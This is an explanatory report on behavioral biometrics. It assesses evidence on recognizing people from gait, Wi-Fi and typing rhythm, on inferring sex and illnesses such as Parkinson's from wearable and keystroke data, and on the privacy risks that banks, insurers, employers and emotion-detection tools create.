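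The other two datasets include changes of clothing. CCPG has 200 people in various outfits. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) lists a 2025 system that identifies 82.8% of walks on CCPG when people change their whole outfit, 89.0% when they change only the top and 84.6% when they change only the trousers. Changing trousers may lower accuracy more than changing the top because trousers hide the legs.

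SUSTech1K, a dataset of 1,050 people recorded outdoors, is harder. The same system gets 91.1% right under normal conditions, but 64.0% when the clothing changes and 28.2% at night. Another system, in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026), reaches 64.8% with changed clothing, so the weakness isn't limited to one design. The night result is low because a program can't cut out a good silhouette from a dark picture. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* raised the night figure to about 39%.

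DeepGaitV2, a widely used system, ranks the right person first 77.7% of the time on GREW, a large outdoor dataset, but it identified only 41% to 49% of the later-session video recordings in *MultiGait*, even though there were far fewer people to choose from. The comparison is rough, and part of the gap must come from training, because GREW provides many more people to learn from. Still, a result of around 80% on a large outdoor dataset probably overstates how well a camera would recognize someone months later.

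### Are thermal cameras, depth cameras and lidar more private?

Companies and researchers often recommend these sensors as a private alternative to video. *MultiGait* calls such claims unsubstantiated, citing examples from seven research papers and from Axis and Lynred, two makers of thermal cameras. Researchers make similar claims about Wi-Fi. Todt and colleagues list nine papers on sensing with radio signals that describe their systems as "privacy-preserving", although several of these systems are meant to identify people.

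The later-session results contradict the claim for gait. With the best system for each sensor, lidar was more accurate than video from all four positions. Depth cameras were more accurate than video from three positions, though only barely from one of them, and thermal cameras were more accurate from one. Only near-infrared cameras were less accurate than video from every position.

This is probably because the camera systems reduce every recording to silhouettes, discarding the extra detail in video. The silhouettes from video may also have been worse, which could account for some of the difference. The researchers relied on a neural network to find the person in video, while for depth images they could subtract an image of the empty room.

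This comparison leaves out faces, however. A computer can recognize a face among millions from video, but a low-resolution thermal image or a cloud of laser points shows much less of the face. Replacing video cameras with lidar therefore probably protects people from face recognition, but it doesn't protect them from gait recognition, and calling the sensor "privacy-friendly" hides that difference. The same applies to the lidar and depth cameras on household robots.

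These sensors also reveal sex. From their best positions, all the cameras and lidar distinguished men from women with at least 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Lidar and depth cameras reached 99.7%, slightly more than video. Radar and Wi-Fi were between 60% and 79% accurate. Estimates of age were mostly no better than guessing, but all participants were between 18 and 34, so the test had little chance of succeeding.

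### Protecting Wi-Fi in its technical standard

People who walk past a Wi-Fi network can't change its settings, so protection has to come from the devices on it. In Dumé (2025), *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, Todt and Strufe call for privacy safeguards in 802.11bf, an amendment that adds support for sensing to the Wi-Fi standard. Their call came too late to change the amendment, which IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the standard, had released two months earlier.

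In 2023 a reviewer of the draft Wi-Fi sensing amendment asked for protection against eavesdropping on the sensing signals. In *LB272 Privacy Comments Resolution*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed rejecting the request because the group had not agreed on what sensing privacy meant. IEEE (2025) lists protected versions of several sensing messages in the finished amendment, including measurement reports. But the BFId system uses ordinary beamforming feedback, which Wi-Fi devices send even when no one is using them for sensing.

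A separate amendment, 802.11bi, is more relevant. IEEE says its purpose is to protect users from tracking and profiling. *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) suggested an optional encrypted form of beamforming feedback. *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025), by the amendment's technical editor, lists this encryption among the amendment's features. IEEE published 802.11bi on October 23, 2026.

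In the drafts, a device encrypts its reports only if both it and the router declare support, and some devices may be unable to encrypt them. According to a working document from IEEE (2025), one version of the procedure requires a device to reply almost immediately after the router's signal, which may leave too little time for encryption. Another version allows more time, so the document proposes that devices declare support for each version separately.

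Encrypting the reports would stop a stranger on the street from reading them, but the network's operator could still do so because the router needs them to aim its signal. Anyone with suitable equipment could also still measure the radio channel directly. Older devices will remain in use for years, and Todt told Dumé that millions of them are vulnerable.

*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes adding calibrated noise to the reports, with a mathematical privacy guarantee. If devices added the noise before sending the reports, it could also protect people from the network's operator. However, inaccurate reports can make the router aim its signal badly and lose data. Sending fewer reports would be simpler, but the BFId experiment suggests it would barely help.

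## Checking who is typing from the rhythm of the keys

*Keystroke dynamics* means recognizing people by how they type. It requires no camera or special sensor, because every keyboard already reports when each key is pressed and released. Most systems use it to check a single claim, such as that the person logging in to an account is its owner, rather than to pick out one person among hundreds.

### From key presses to a decision

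Typing systems mostly measure hold times and the gaps between keys. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four versions of the gap, or *flight time*, measured from the press or release of one key to the press or release of the next. The gap between releasing one key and pressing the next can be negative, since fast typists often press the second key before releasing the first.

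Suppose someone types "the". T goes down at 0 milliseconds and up at 95, H goes down at 130 and up at 210, and E goes down at 195 and up at 290. The hold times are therefore 95, 80 and 95 milliseconds, and the gaps are 35 and −15. The table compares this attempt with the account owner's template and with a stranger's attempt (all the timings are invented):

| Feature (milliseconds) | Owner's average | Usual variation | New attempt | Stranger |
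|---|---|---|---|---|
| T held | 90 | 10 | 95 | 110 |
| Gap from T to H | 40 | 20 | 35 | 80 |
| H held | 85 | 10 | 80 | 95 |
| Gap from H to E | −20 | 10 | −15 | 30 |
| E held | 100 | 10 | 95 | 90 |

A simple system divides each difference from the average by the usual variation and adds up the results:

$$D=\sum_i \frac{|x_i-m_i|}{s_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is a new measurement, $m_i$ the owner's average and $s_i$ the usual variation. The new attempt scores 2.25 and the stranger's scores 11, so a threshold of 6 would separate them. Nearly half of the stranger's score comes from the gap between H and E, where the owner reliably overlaps the keys and the stranger doesn't. An owner typing with one hand would lose that overlap too, and the system might lock them out.

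This method has to learn from each owner's typing how much each feature varies. A neural network can instead learn in advance, from other people's typing, which differences matter. *TypeNet* (2020) describes a network that learns this from pairs of typing samples, some by the same person and some by different people, much as gait networks do with walks. The network is trained only once. To enroll someone new, the system stores the embeddings of a few samples of their typing, then measures how far later typing lies from them.

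### The Keystroke Verification Challenge

*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the Keystroke Verification Challenge, a public competition to build such systems with data from more than 185,000 people. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland had collected the data to study how fast and how accurately people type. Participants read, memorized and typed 15 English sentences, typically about 50 characters long.

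The organizers tested eight teams' systems on 15,000 people typing on computers and 5,000 typing on phones. For each person, they used five sentences as the template, the other ten as genuine attempts and 20 sentences by other people as false ones. Half of these impostors had the same sex and age group as the person they were compared with. The same system won both contests. It came from a team with a single member, at the University of Buenos Aires:

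| Error rate | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 3.33% | 3.61% |
| False non-match rate at a 10% false match rate | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| False non-match rate at a 1% false match rate | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| False non-match rate at a 0.1% false match rate | 44.17% | 63.62% |

The equal error rates are impressive for a single typed sentence, but the system rejects far more genuine attempts at stricter thresholds. Even against impostors who weren't trying to imitate anyone, it rejects about half of genuine attempts in the last row, which allows one false match in 1,000. NIST's limit for logins is ten times stricter, at one in 10,000.

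Stragapede and colleagues also report that the same system had much lower equal error rates, 0.77% on computers and 1.03% on phones, when each person had a separate threshold. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the organizers chose each person's threshold using the same 30 scores they used to measure the errors. A real system couldn't choose thresholds this way, since it can't know in advance which attempts will be genuine.

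They suggest that typing rhythm could also link several accounts to one person, for example to find people who harass others under new names. But this would mean searching many accounts, so most of the matches could easily be wrong.

A newer system has a similar equal error rate on passwords. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, report 3.77% on GREYC, a dataset of 133 people. After login, their program keeps monitoring how the user types and asks for the password again if the rhythm changes suspiciously. This system can't be ranked against the Challenge winner because the two were tested on different data.

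### Passwords typed over eight weeks

All 15 sentences in the Challenge came from one sitting on one device. To measure what happens over time, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, used recordings of 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. The passwords had about 6 to 12 characters, and everyone typed the same ones. The researchers compared four systems and always tested them on people who weren't in the training data. The equal error rates rose with the number of weeks between enrollment and test:

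| System | Same week | One week later | Seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scaled differences, as in the example above | 21.0% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Decision trees | 17.2% | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| Recurrent network, modeled on TypeNet | 27.2% | 29.0% | 37.1% |
| Transformer, a newer kind of network | 14.6% | 18.4% | 25.5% |

On average, the chance of a wrong decision rose by 1.7 percentage points a week. For the most accurate system, about a third of the total rise came in the first week, so moving to another sitting may itself account for much of the rise. At a 1% false match rate, the four systems rejected between 80% and 95% of genuine attempts, averaged over all the gaps, so none of them would be usable at that setting.

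The researchers estimate that a change of keyboard accounts for only half a percentage point of the rise. Participants switched from university computers to their own in the fifth week, when a COVID-19 lockdown began. Errors also rose between neighboring weeks, and most of those pairs of weeks didn't span the switch.

Changing devices can matter more than that. Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained a system to recognize 114 people on a tablet, using a lot of typing from their phones and a little from the tablet. Its equal error rate was 14.2%, even though each sample contained 150 keystrokes, about three times as many as a sentence in the Challenge.

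### Why the two sets of results differ

The passage of time explains why Parkinson's error rates rose, but not why they were already so high at the start. In the first column of the table, the template and test come from the same week, much as in the Challenge, yet the best system makes over four times as many errors as the Challenge winner.

Length is one likely reason, because a 50-character sentence contains several times as many hold times and gaps as a password. Among Parkinson's passwords, each extra character lowered the chance of a wrong decision by about two percentage points, so the difference between 6 and 12 characters is large.

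Another likely reason is the number of people in the training data. The Challenge gave teams data from about 115,000 computer users, whereas Parkinson and colleagues trained each network on about 51. They point out that both network designs were meant for thousands of people. But the small training set can't be the whole explanation, because their simplest method needs no training and had an equal error rate of 21.0%, compared with 9.6% for a similar method in an older experiment. They suspect that their test was also harder in other ways, for instance because they compared each person with every available impostor, but they couldn't separate the causes.

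Neither project tested a network trained on a huge number of people and applied to long stretches of typing months after enrollment, the combination closest to a bank's situation. The ageing result suggests that such a system should keep updating its templates. Parkinson and colleagues found that storing five samples at the start instead of one reduced the average error rate of their best system only from 23.0% to 21.2%.

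### How banks use typing against fraud

Banks combine typing data with data on other behavior. BNZ, a bank in New Zealand, tells customers in its notice *What behavioural biometrics is* that it collects information on how they type, swipe, tap, scroll and navigate, along with details about their device. Other software also measures the phone's angle, finger pressure and mouse movements, according to 9to5Mac, a technology news site. Some of it deliberately causes small glitches, such as making the cursor disappear for a fraction of a second, because people react to them differently. This stretches the idea of incidental data, since the software provokes the behavior it records.

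The software compares this behavior with the customer's profile and produces a score. If the match is poor, the customer may have to scan a fingerprint or take a selfie, according to Biometric Update's *Behavioral biometrics*. This appeals to banks because it can catch a thief who has the right password or who takes over after the customer has logged in.

Most of the evidence that checking typing rhythm reduces fraud comes from companies promoting it. BioCatch, which sells software that does this, announced a successful trial at NatWest, a large British bank that had used the software with some business customers since early 2016. Biometric Update's *Behavioural biometrics technology helps UK bank combat fraud* repeats the company's statement that the system captures more than 500 points of behavior. These include hand tremors, which can also be a sign of illness. Microsoft credits BioCatch's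 software with stopping fraud at another bank in real time. A convincing test would compare fraud losses with and without the software and count how many honest customers it interrupted.

The Challenge results allow a rough estimate of the interruptions. Suppose thieves are behind 100 of a million banking sessions, and the bank's system is as good as the Challenge winner on computers. At a 1% false match rate, it would flag 99 of the thieves, but also about 120,000 honest customers. At a 10% false match rate, it would flag 90 thieves and only about 5,100 honest customers. A bank would probably prefer the looser setting, because the password still stops most thieves and an honest customer only has to take a selfie.

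This estimate could be too high or too low. Banks can use more than typing to identify customers, but their templates also get older. The Challenge data include which keys people pressed, while ASB's *Behavioural Security*, a notice from another New Zealand bank, says the bank's system can't see what customers type. If that system doesn't use any information about which keys are pressed, it may recognize typists less well.

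Recognizing the customer also does nothing to stop scams that trick the customer into making the payment. To detect those, a system has to look for other signs, perhaps unusual hesitation, so it moves from checking who a person is toward guessing what state they are in.

Banks seem to vary widely in how much they tell customers about the monitoring. ASB promises to use the data only against fraud and scams, not for marketing. Customers who object can still use the phone, cash machines or a branch, but in practice they have to give up online banking. An NZ Herald article from before 2020 quoted a complaint that companies were using these systems "with no notice of any kind." It also reported that BioCatch had profiles of about 70 million people, and that many banks let outside vendors hold their customers' data. The business magazine Raconteur notes that financial institutions don't usually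 disclose how much they monitor clients, and that customers may have agreed to the monitoring in confusing terms and conditions.

At the looser setting above, one thief in ten would pass without trying to imitate the account holder's rhythm. Komando (2026) therefore overstated the protection in a July 2026 consumer column, *Your bank already knows it's you, by the way you type*, which called the monitoring invisible and told readers that a thief can't fake their rhythms.

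### What login models reveal about sex

In the Challenge, one team's system gave clearly different scores to impostors who shared the real user's age or sex than to those who didn't, which suggests that typing data carries information about these traits. Researchers have also tried to predict people's native language and emotions from their typing. Stragapede and colleagues call typing "privacy-friendly" because the Challenge systems were about equally accurate for men and women and for different ages. Equal accuracy shows that a system is fair, but it doesn't measure how much the typing data reveals.

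In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether login models reveal people's sex. They ran recordings through 11 models built to recognize people by typing and touch, gait, gaze or voice, and collected the resulting embeddings. They then trained simple classifiers to predict each person's sex from the embeddings alone, and reported the most accurate classifier for each model. An attacker could train the same kind of classifier for any login model they can run, then use it to predict the sex of strangers.

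The researchers compare all their results with the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column below gives a tougher comparison, the score for always naming the more common sex in the dataset with the highest result:

| Type of data | Lowest result | Highest result | Always naming the more common sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and touch | 61.3% | 69.1% | 61% |
| Gait, from motion sensors | 50.2% | 70.4% | 50% |
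| Gaze | 56.9% | 77.8% | 53% |
| Voice | 86.1% | 94.8% | 55% |

The 69.1% accuracy for typing is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a dataset of 60 men and 39 women, so always answering "male" would do nearly as well if the test group had the same mix. The test also seems to have used only 42 samples, since all the accuracy figures for this dataset are multiples of 1/42. If so, the classifier got 29 right, and its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 54% to 81%. Still, the classifiers were right 61% to 67% of the time on two other typing datasets with a more even mix, so typing probably does reveal sex to a small extent.

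How much a model reveals also depends on its training. On the same gaze recordings, a model trained to compare recordings with one another revealed sex with 77.8% accuracy, while one trained to match recordings to known people did so with 57.6% accuracy. *MultiGait* recommends the first kind of training for recognizing people across sessions, so better recognition may somewhat reduce privacy.

### Removing sex from the embeddings

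Khan and colleagues tried four ways of changing the embeddings so that classifiers could no longer predict sex but the system could still recognize people. One of the models they changed uses phone typing together with motion sensor data:

| Method | Equal error rate | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.24% | 63.5% |
| PASS, which tries to keep the arrangement of the embeddings | 12.25% | 56.9% |
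| AED, which trains a network to rewrite embeddings so that another can't tell the sex | 13.01% | 53.4% |
| HSIC, which reduces the statistical link between embedding and sex | 34.95% | 52.0% |
| IVE, which deletes the parts of the embedding most closely related to sex | 44.71% | 55.4% |

IVE made the login system practically useless, since an equal error rate of 50% is no better than chance. It also hid typists' sex less well than AED did, while reducing login accuracy far more.

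Khan and colleagues conclude that information about sex is hard to remove from typing embeddings because the same timings carry both identity and sex, while the two are easier to separate in voice embeddings. The voice results fit this explanation. For one voice model, AED cut the accuracy of predicting sex from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the equal error rate rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%.

The typing results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In the table above, AED hid most of the information while adding less than one percentage point of error. When the same model used typing without motion data, AED brought the prediction of sex down to exactly 50%, and the equal error rate rose from 15.42% to 16.16%. But with a different typing model on the same data, AED made sex slightly easier to predict. A developer would therefore have to test each method on their own model.

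Cleaning the embeddings can protect customers if someone steals the stored templates, but it doesn't stop a bank or its software supplier from training a classifier on the original key timings, which they also receive.

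## Detecting Parkinson's disease and other illness from everyday movement

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which makes people slow, stiff and often shaky. By the time of diagnosis, patients have usually lost 50% to 70% of these cells. Their movement often starts to change earlier, so a watch or keyboard might detect the disease before they suspect they are ill. Parkinson's is therefore a good test of how much someone could learn about a person's health from incidental behavioral data.

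### Wrist movement years before diagnosis

Between 2013 and 2015, about 104,000 UK Biobank participants wore an accelerometer on one wrist for a week. In *Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (2023), Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues checked health records to see who later developed Parkinson's. They found 196 people who were diagnosed more than two years after the recording, with an average gap of 4.3 years. From 7 a.m. to midnight, these people had moved less than others of the same age and sex. The researchers saw no such drop before diagnosis of conditions such as dementia and osteoarthritis.

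The researchers then trained simple statistical models to pick out the 113 future patients with complete data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged people who are future patients, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. In a group where half the people were future patients, the model scored 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among about 33,000 people from the general population, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.003 for guessing. In this more realistic group, the score was about twenty times that of guessing, but on average about 93% of the people flagged were false alarms. Predictions from genes, blood tests, lifestyle and known early symptoms scored lower, at 0.03 or less.

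Two studies from August 2026 used the same recordings with longer follow-up. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations for time to diagnosis*, had data on 383 people who were later diagnosed. Their model counts how often people switch between states, such as from light sleep to waking. Its AUC was high, at 0.855, but its precision-recall score was only 0.054. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare a disease is, so it can be high even when most alarms are false.

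In *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis*, Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues (2026) examined how people walked before they were diagnosed. Those diagnosed within 40 months had averaged 4,043 steps a day, compared with 6,370 for people who stayed free of the disease. Part of this gap is due to age, since the future patients were over six years older on average. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers found that people diagnosed within five years still took fewer steps, and that those diagnosed more than 6.7 years later had a lower top walking speed. Oddly, they did not find a lower top speed in people diagnosed between five and 6.7 years later.

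These studies can't independently confirm one another, because they all analyze the same week of data from the same volunteers. Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Movement-Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, tested the 2023 models on other people, using German and British volunteers with a sleep disorder that makes people act out their dreams. Nearly 90% of people with this disorder go on to develop Parkinson's or a related dementia. The models distinguished these volunteers from healthy people with an AUC of 0.59 in the German group and 0.62 in the British group, down from 0.72 in UK Biobank.

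Kahl and colleagues suspect that UK Biobank often records a diagnosis years late, so some of the "future patients" may already have had symptoms when they wore the device. This seems plausible, but the new test wasn't an exact repeat. People with the sleep disorder may be further from a diagnosis than the UK Biobank patients were, and both groups were small. Still, the drop makes the claim that the disease can be detected years ahead look considerably weaker than in 2023.

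### Typing and mouse movements

Earlier researchers had looked for Parkinson's in typing. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016) introduced neuroQWERTY, a program that needs only hold times, which are typically around 100 milliseconds. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the hold times into consecutive blocks.
2. For each block it calculates seven numbers, four describing how the hold times are distributed and three describing how much they vary.
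3. A model trained on other people's typing turns these numbers into a score for each block.
4. The average of these scores is the person's result.

The program doesn't need a record of which keys people press, so a bank that can't see what its customers type, as ASB promises it can't, could still collect all the data this method requires.

The first typing tests took place in a clinic. *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction* (2018) describes a test in which 52 people, 25 of them with the disease, used their own laptops at home as usual. *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom* reports that the home version had a sensitivity (the share of patients it flags) of 73% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease it does not flag) of 69%. The scores' correlation with doctors' examinations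 was also lower at home (0.34) than in the clinic (0.50). The same review lists a typing study by Adams and others with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%, so results vary widely between studies.

Search engine logs provided far more data. White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz trained classifiers on the logs of 31.3 million people in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (2018). The logs contain more than mouse movements, so the results don't show how much the movements alone reveal. A 2019 follow-up, *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, focused on tremor in the cursor's path and proposed opt-in screening.

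Recent typing research often follows people who already have a diagnosis. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, report that daily variation in how long patients hold down keys is related to how strongly they say Parkinson's affects them. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* (2025) discusses a phone keyboard that recorded 102 people with that disease for two weeks. Their typing correlated weakly to moderately with disability, thinking and hand dexterity. Such data could help doctors monitor diagnosed patients but would be a poor way to detect new cases.

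### How many alarms are false

A test's sensitivity and specificity don't tell a flagged person how likely they are to have the disease. This probability, the *predictive value*, also depends on how common the disease is:

$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{sf}{sf+(1-c)(1-f)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $f$ the share of people who have the disease. By March 2021, about 0.76% of UK Biobank participants had a Parkinson's diagnosis. They were all between 40 and 69 when they joined, so the share in the whole population is lower.

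Suppose neuroQWERTY runs in the background on the computers of 100,000 people like them. About 760 would have Parkinson's, and the program would flag 555 of them. It would also flag 31% of the other 99,240, or 30,764 people, so about 1.8% of the alarms would be correct. In the home study, nearly half the participants had the disease, so the same error rates would make about two thirds of the alarms correct.

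The search engine classifiers make fewer mistakes at strict settings. The table applies their published error rates to the same 100,000 people:

| Method and setting | Patients flagged, out of 760 | Others flagged | Predictive value | False alarms per patient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuroQWERTY at home | 555 | 30,764 | 1.8% | 55 |
| Search logs, 10% of others flagged | 632 | 9,924 | 6% | 16 |
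| Search logs, 1% of others flagged | 319 | 992 | 24% | 3 |
| Search logs, 0.1% of others flagged | 263 | 99 | 73% | 0.4 |

The result in the last row is impressive, although the classifier misses about two thirds of the patients. Its predictive value would stay at 73% outside the original data only if it still flagged just 0.1% of people without the disease. If it flagged 0.5%, the predictive value would fall to 35%. White and colleagues say that accuracy and reproducibility need more work.

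Detection is likely to be harder in real use than these calculations suggest. They cover people who already have Parkinson's, while those who will develop it in the next few years are rarer and show weaker signs. Many people without Parkinson's will also have conditions that resemble it. *Label-Efficient Bilateral Attention for Parkinson's Disease Screening from Wrist-Worn IMU Signals* (Zannat, 2026) reports that a wrist-sensor model had a sensitivity of 99.4% when distinguishing patients from healthy people, but 81.2% when distinguishing them from people with similar disorders. A household robot that detected a tremor would also have difficulty telling Parkinson's from similar disorders.

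Low prevalence can also reduce the predictive value of tests that people take deliberately. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (2026) reports that a remote screening tool had its highest specificity when people used it unsupervised, but its predictive value was lower in that group than in the supervised group, probably because a smaller share of the unsupervised users had Parkinson's.

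### Foundation models for wearable data

Each method so far targets one disease. A *foundation model* is a network that is first trained on a huge amount of unlabeled data and can then learn many tasks from relatively few labeled examples.

*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that Apple built from 2.5 billion hours of data on 162,000 volunteers. Its inputs are hourly averages of 27 measures that watches and phones calculate, such as steps, walking speed and heart rate. Like recognition systems, the network learned to give similar embeddings to different weeks from the same person, but Erturk and colleagues used the embeddings to predict health and personal traits.

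They tested the model on 57 tasks, including past diagnoses, medication, pregnancy and sleep. They also compared it with an earlier model trained on the raw pulse signal from the watch's light sensor. These are some of the results:

| What the model predicts | Behavior | Raw pulse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep duration (share of variation explained) | 59% | 11% | 60% |
| Respiratory infection (AUC) | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
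| Injury (AUC) | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Pregnancy (AUC) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |

Behavioral data worked far better than the raw pulse for sleep, partly because the watch records the pulse only a few times a day. It was only slightly better for infection and injury. Across 47 past diagnoses and medications, behavioral data did better on 18 and the pulse on 29. Apple's definition of "behavior" also includes heart rate and body weight, so the model's results don't show what movement alone reveals.

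In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues at Google later used a much larger group, training a model called SensorFM on data from five million people with Fitbit or Pixel watches. They tested it on 35 tasks with about 14,000 other people. Its AUC was 0.912 for predicting whether someone was working, 0.814 for whether they had Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes), and 0.753 for whether they had a disability. Some of these predictions may be indirect. For example, the model estimates age closely, and age is a good clue to whether someone has retired.

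Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, used step counts alone to predict 21 conditions, with an AUC of 0.85 for diabetes and 0.83 for heart failure. They call step data "inherently privacy-preserving", which is hard to reconcile with those results. An attacker doesn't need a foundation model either, since a simple method using ordinary step statistics reached an average AUC of 0.71 across the conditions, compared with 0.73 for the foundation model.

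In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Apple's model and an earlier one from Google, and tested them on 11,894 iPhone and Apple Watch users. Neither predicted medical conditions better than a simple linear model that received age, sex, body mass index and basic statistics from the devices. The comparison was somewhat unfair because only the linear model received age, sex and body mass index directly. The participants had also contributed a median of only eight days of data.

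The result still suggests that much apparent disease detection comes from inferring that someone is old or overweight. SensorFM outperformed a model using only such basic facts on 24 of 30 tasks, so the largest models probably do learn something more. The distinction matters less for privacy than for medicine, because an outsider with only the movement data could guess at a diagnosis either way.

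### Depression in one person and among strangers

Depressed people often move less and type differently, but the evidence on typing is limited. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (2022) reviews 41 typing studies. Of these, 25 cover Parkinson's, with 3,791 patients in total, and only ten cover psychiatric disorders, with 374 patients. One study of bipolar disorder supplied 227 of these psychiatric patients, and another had 11. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (2026) still describes research on phone typing and mental health as at an early stage.

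*Keying Into Cognition* (2026) uses everyday phone typing to estimate how quickly people with mood disorders think and how well they plan and control their actions. These estimates may be useful to their doctors, but the study doesn't show that typing data can be used to identify people with depression.

Movement data has been collected from far more people, but the results have been modest. SensorFM detected mild depression with an AUC of 0.726, using heart and skin measurements as well as movement. Wu and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.66 with step counts. Schuetz and colleagues tested models of mental well-being on phone and watch data, and their best model improved on the linear one by 1.6%, well within the margin of error.

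These results come from comparing people with one another, not from tracking changes in one person. Suppose Anna normally walks 10,000 steps a day but drops to 6,000 when she is depressed, while Ben is well and always walks 4,000. A program that has a record of Anna's usual level can detect the drop, but one that only compares her with other people would be more likely to flag Ben.

Tracking one person over time removes many stable differences between people, such as age, job and fitness, but it requires a long record and some periods when the person's condition is known. A holiday or a sprained ankle can still be mistaken for an illness. Apple's model addressed changes over time for infection, injury and pregnancy, but not for depression. Narayanswamy and colleagues warn that a population model isn't the same as a forecast for an individual, and call for long-term studies of changes within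 people. Until such studies exist, good results from comparing different people are weak evidence that a phone could warn its owner of a relapse.

### Medical benefit and use against people

No treatment yet slows Parkinson's, so early detection would mainly help researchers at first. Schalkamp and colleagues suggest using wrist data to find volunteers for trials of protective drugs, a use that Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023) also highlights. False alarms are tolerable when recruiting for trials because doctors can examine everyone the model flags before a trial begins. For people who already have the disease, regular typing data could help doctors adjust medication doses between visits. In both cases, the person can agree to the monitoring and benefit from it.

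An insurer could profit from the same model without examining anyone. If 7% of a flagged group will develop Parkinson's, compared with 0.3% of everybody, charging the whole group more could pay off even though 93% of its members won't get the disease. So low predictive value doesn't protect people from this use. Insurers already buy phone motion data to judge driving, and they might also want watch data to predict disability and medication, as SensorFM does.

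An employer has a different incentive, because it loses little by rejecting a healthy applicant if there are other good candidates. The applicant, however, may lose a career. Applicants are also unlikely to find out that a score played a part, so they can't point out that they had a sore wrist or a new keyboard. Even if they knew, they could hardly disprove a forecast that they will fall ill in five years.

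Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Kahl and colleagues note that transport habits and daily routines differ between countries and can affect accelerometer data. A model could therefore misclassify habits that are rare in its training data as symptoms. The datasets are also unrepresentative. In *OpenMHC*, 77% of participants were male and 82% were white.

Missed cases can also do harm. Used at home, neuroQWERTY would miss 27% of people with Parkinson's, and some of them might put off seeing a doctor because the test had found nothing wrong. Even a correct warning can be unwelcome, because someone who only wanted to count their steps may not want to learn that they are likely to develop a disease that no treatment can yet slow.

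## Reading emotions at work and the European Union's ban

Myndoor, a startup near Milan, sells employers a plug-in for the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams that estimates how stressed their staff are. Each worker decides whether to turn it on. If they do, an AI model analyzes the word choice in their messages, not their typing rhythm, and the plug-in gives them a stress assessment with suggestions.

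Employers can't see individual results, but they can request a weekly report on the overall stress level of the workers who use the plug-in. According to *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026*, a decision by Italy's data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2026), Myndoor produces a report only if at least ten workers are using the plug-in, and the Teams version covers the whole workforce, never a single department. Only one company had ever received a report.

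A group average can still reveal an individual's score. In an invented example, ten workers have an average stress score of 40 out of 100, and the average rises to 44 when an eleventh worker joins. If nobody else's score has changed, the newcomer's score is 11 × 44 − 10 × 40 = 84. A manager who knows who has just installed the plug-in could work this out. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the authority couldn't rule out that employers would trace results back to individual workers.

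The authority closed its investigation in May 2026 without finding a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning*. But it formally warned Myndoor that giving employers such reports would probably break the law. Italian employers may not collect information that is irrelevant to the job, which the authority says includes workers' emotional state. The authority also cited the European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work.

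### Evidence from typing and walking

To test an emotion detector, researchers need to know what people actually felt, which no laboratory test can measure. If they ask people to act out emotions, they measure how well a program recognizes acting. A program trained on observers' judgments of what someone feels learns to reproduce those judgments, which may be wrong. Asking people what they feel comes closer, but they may not know or may not want to say.

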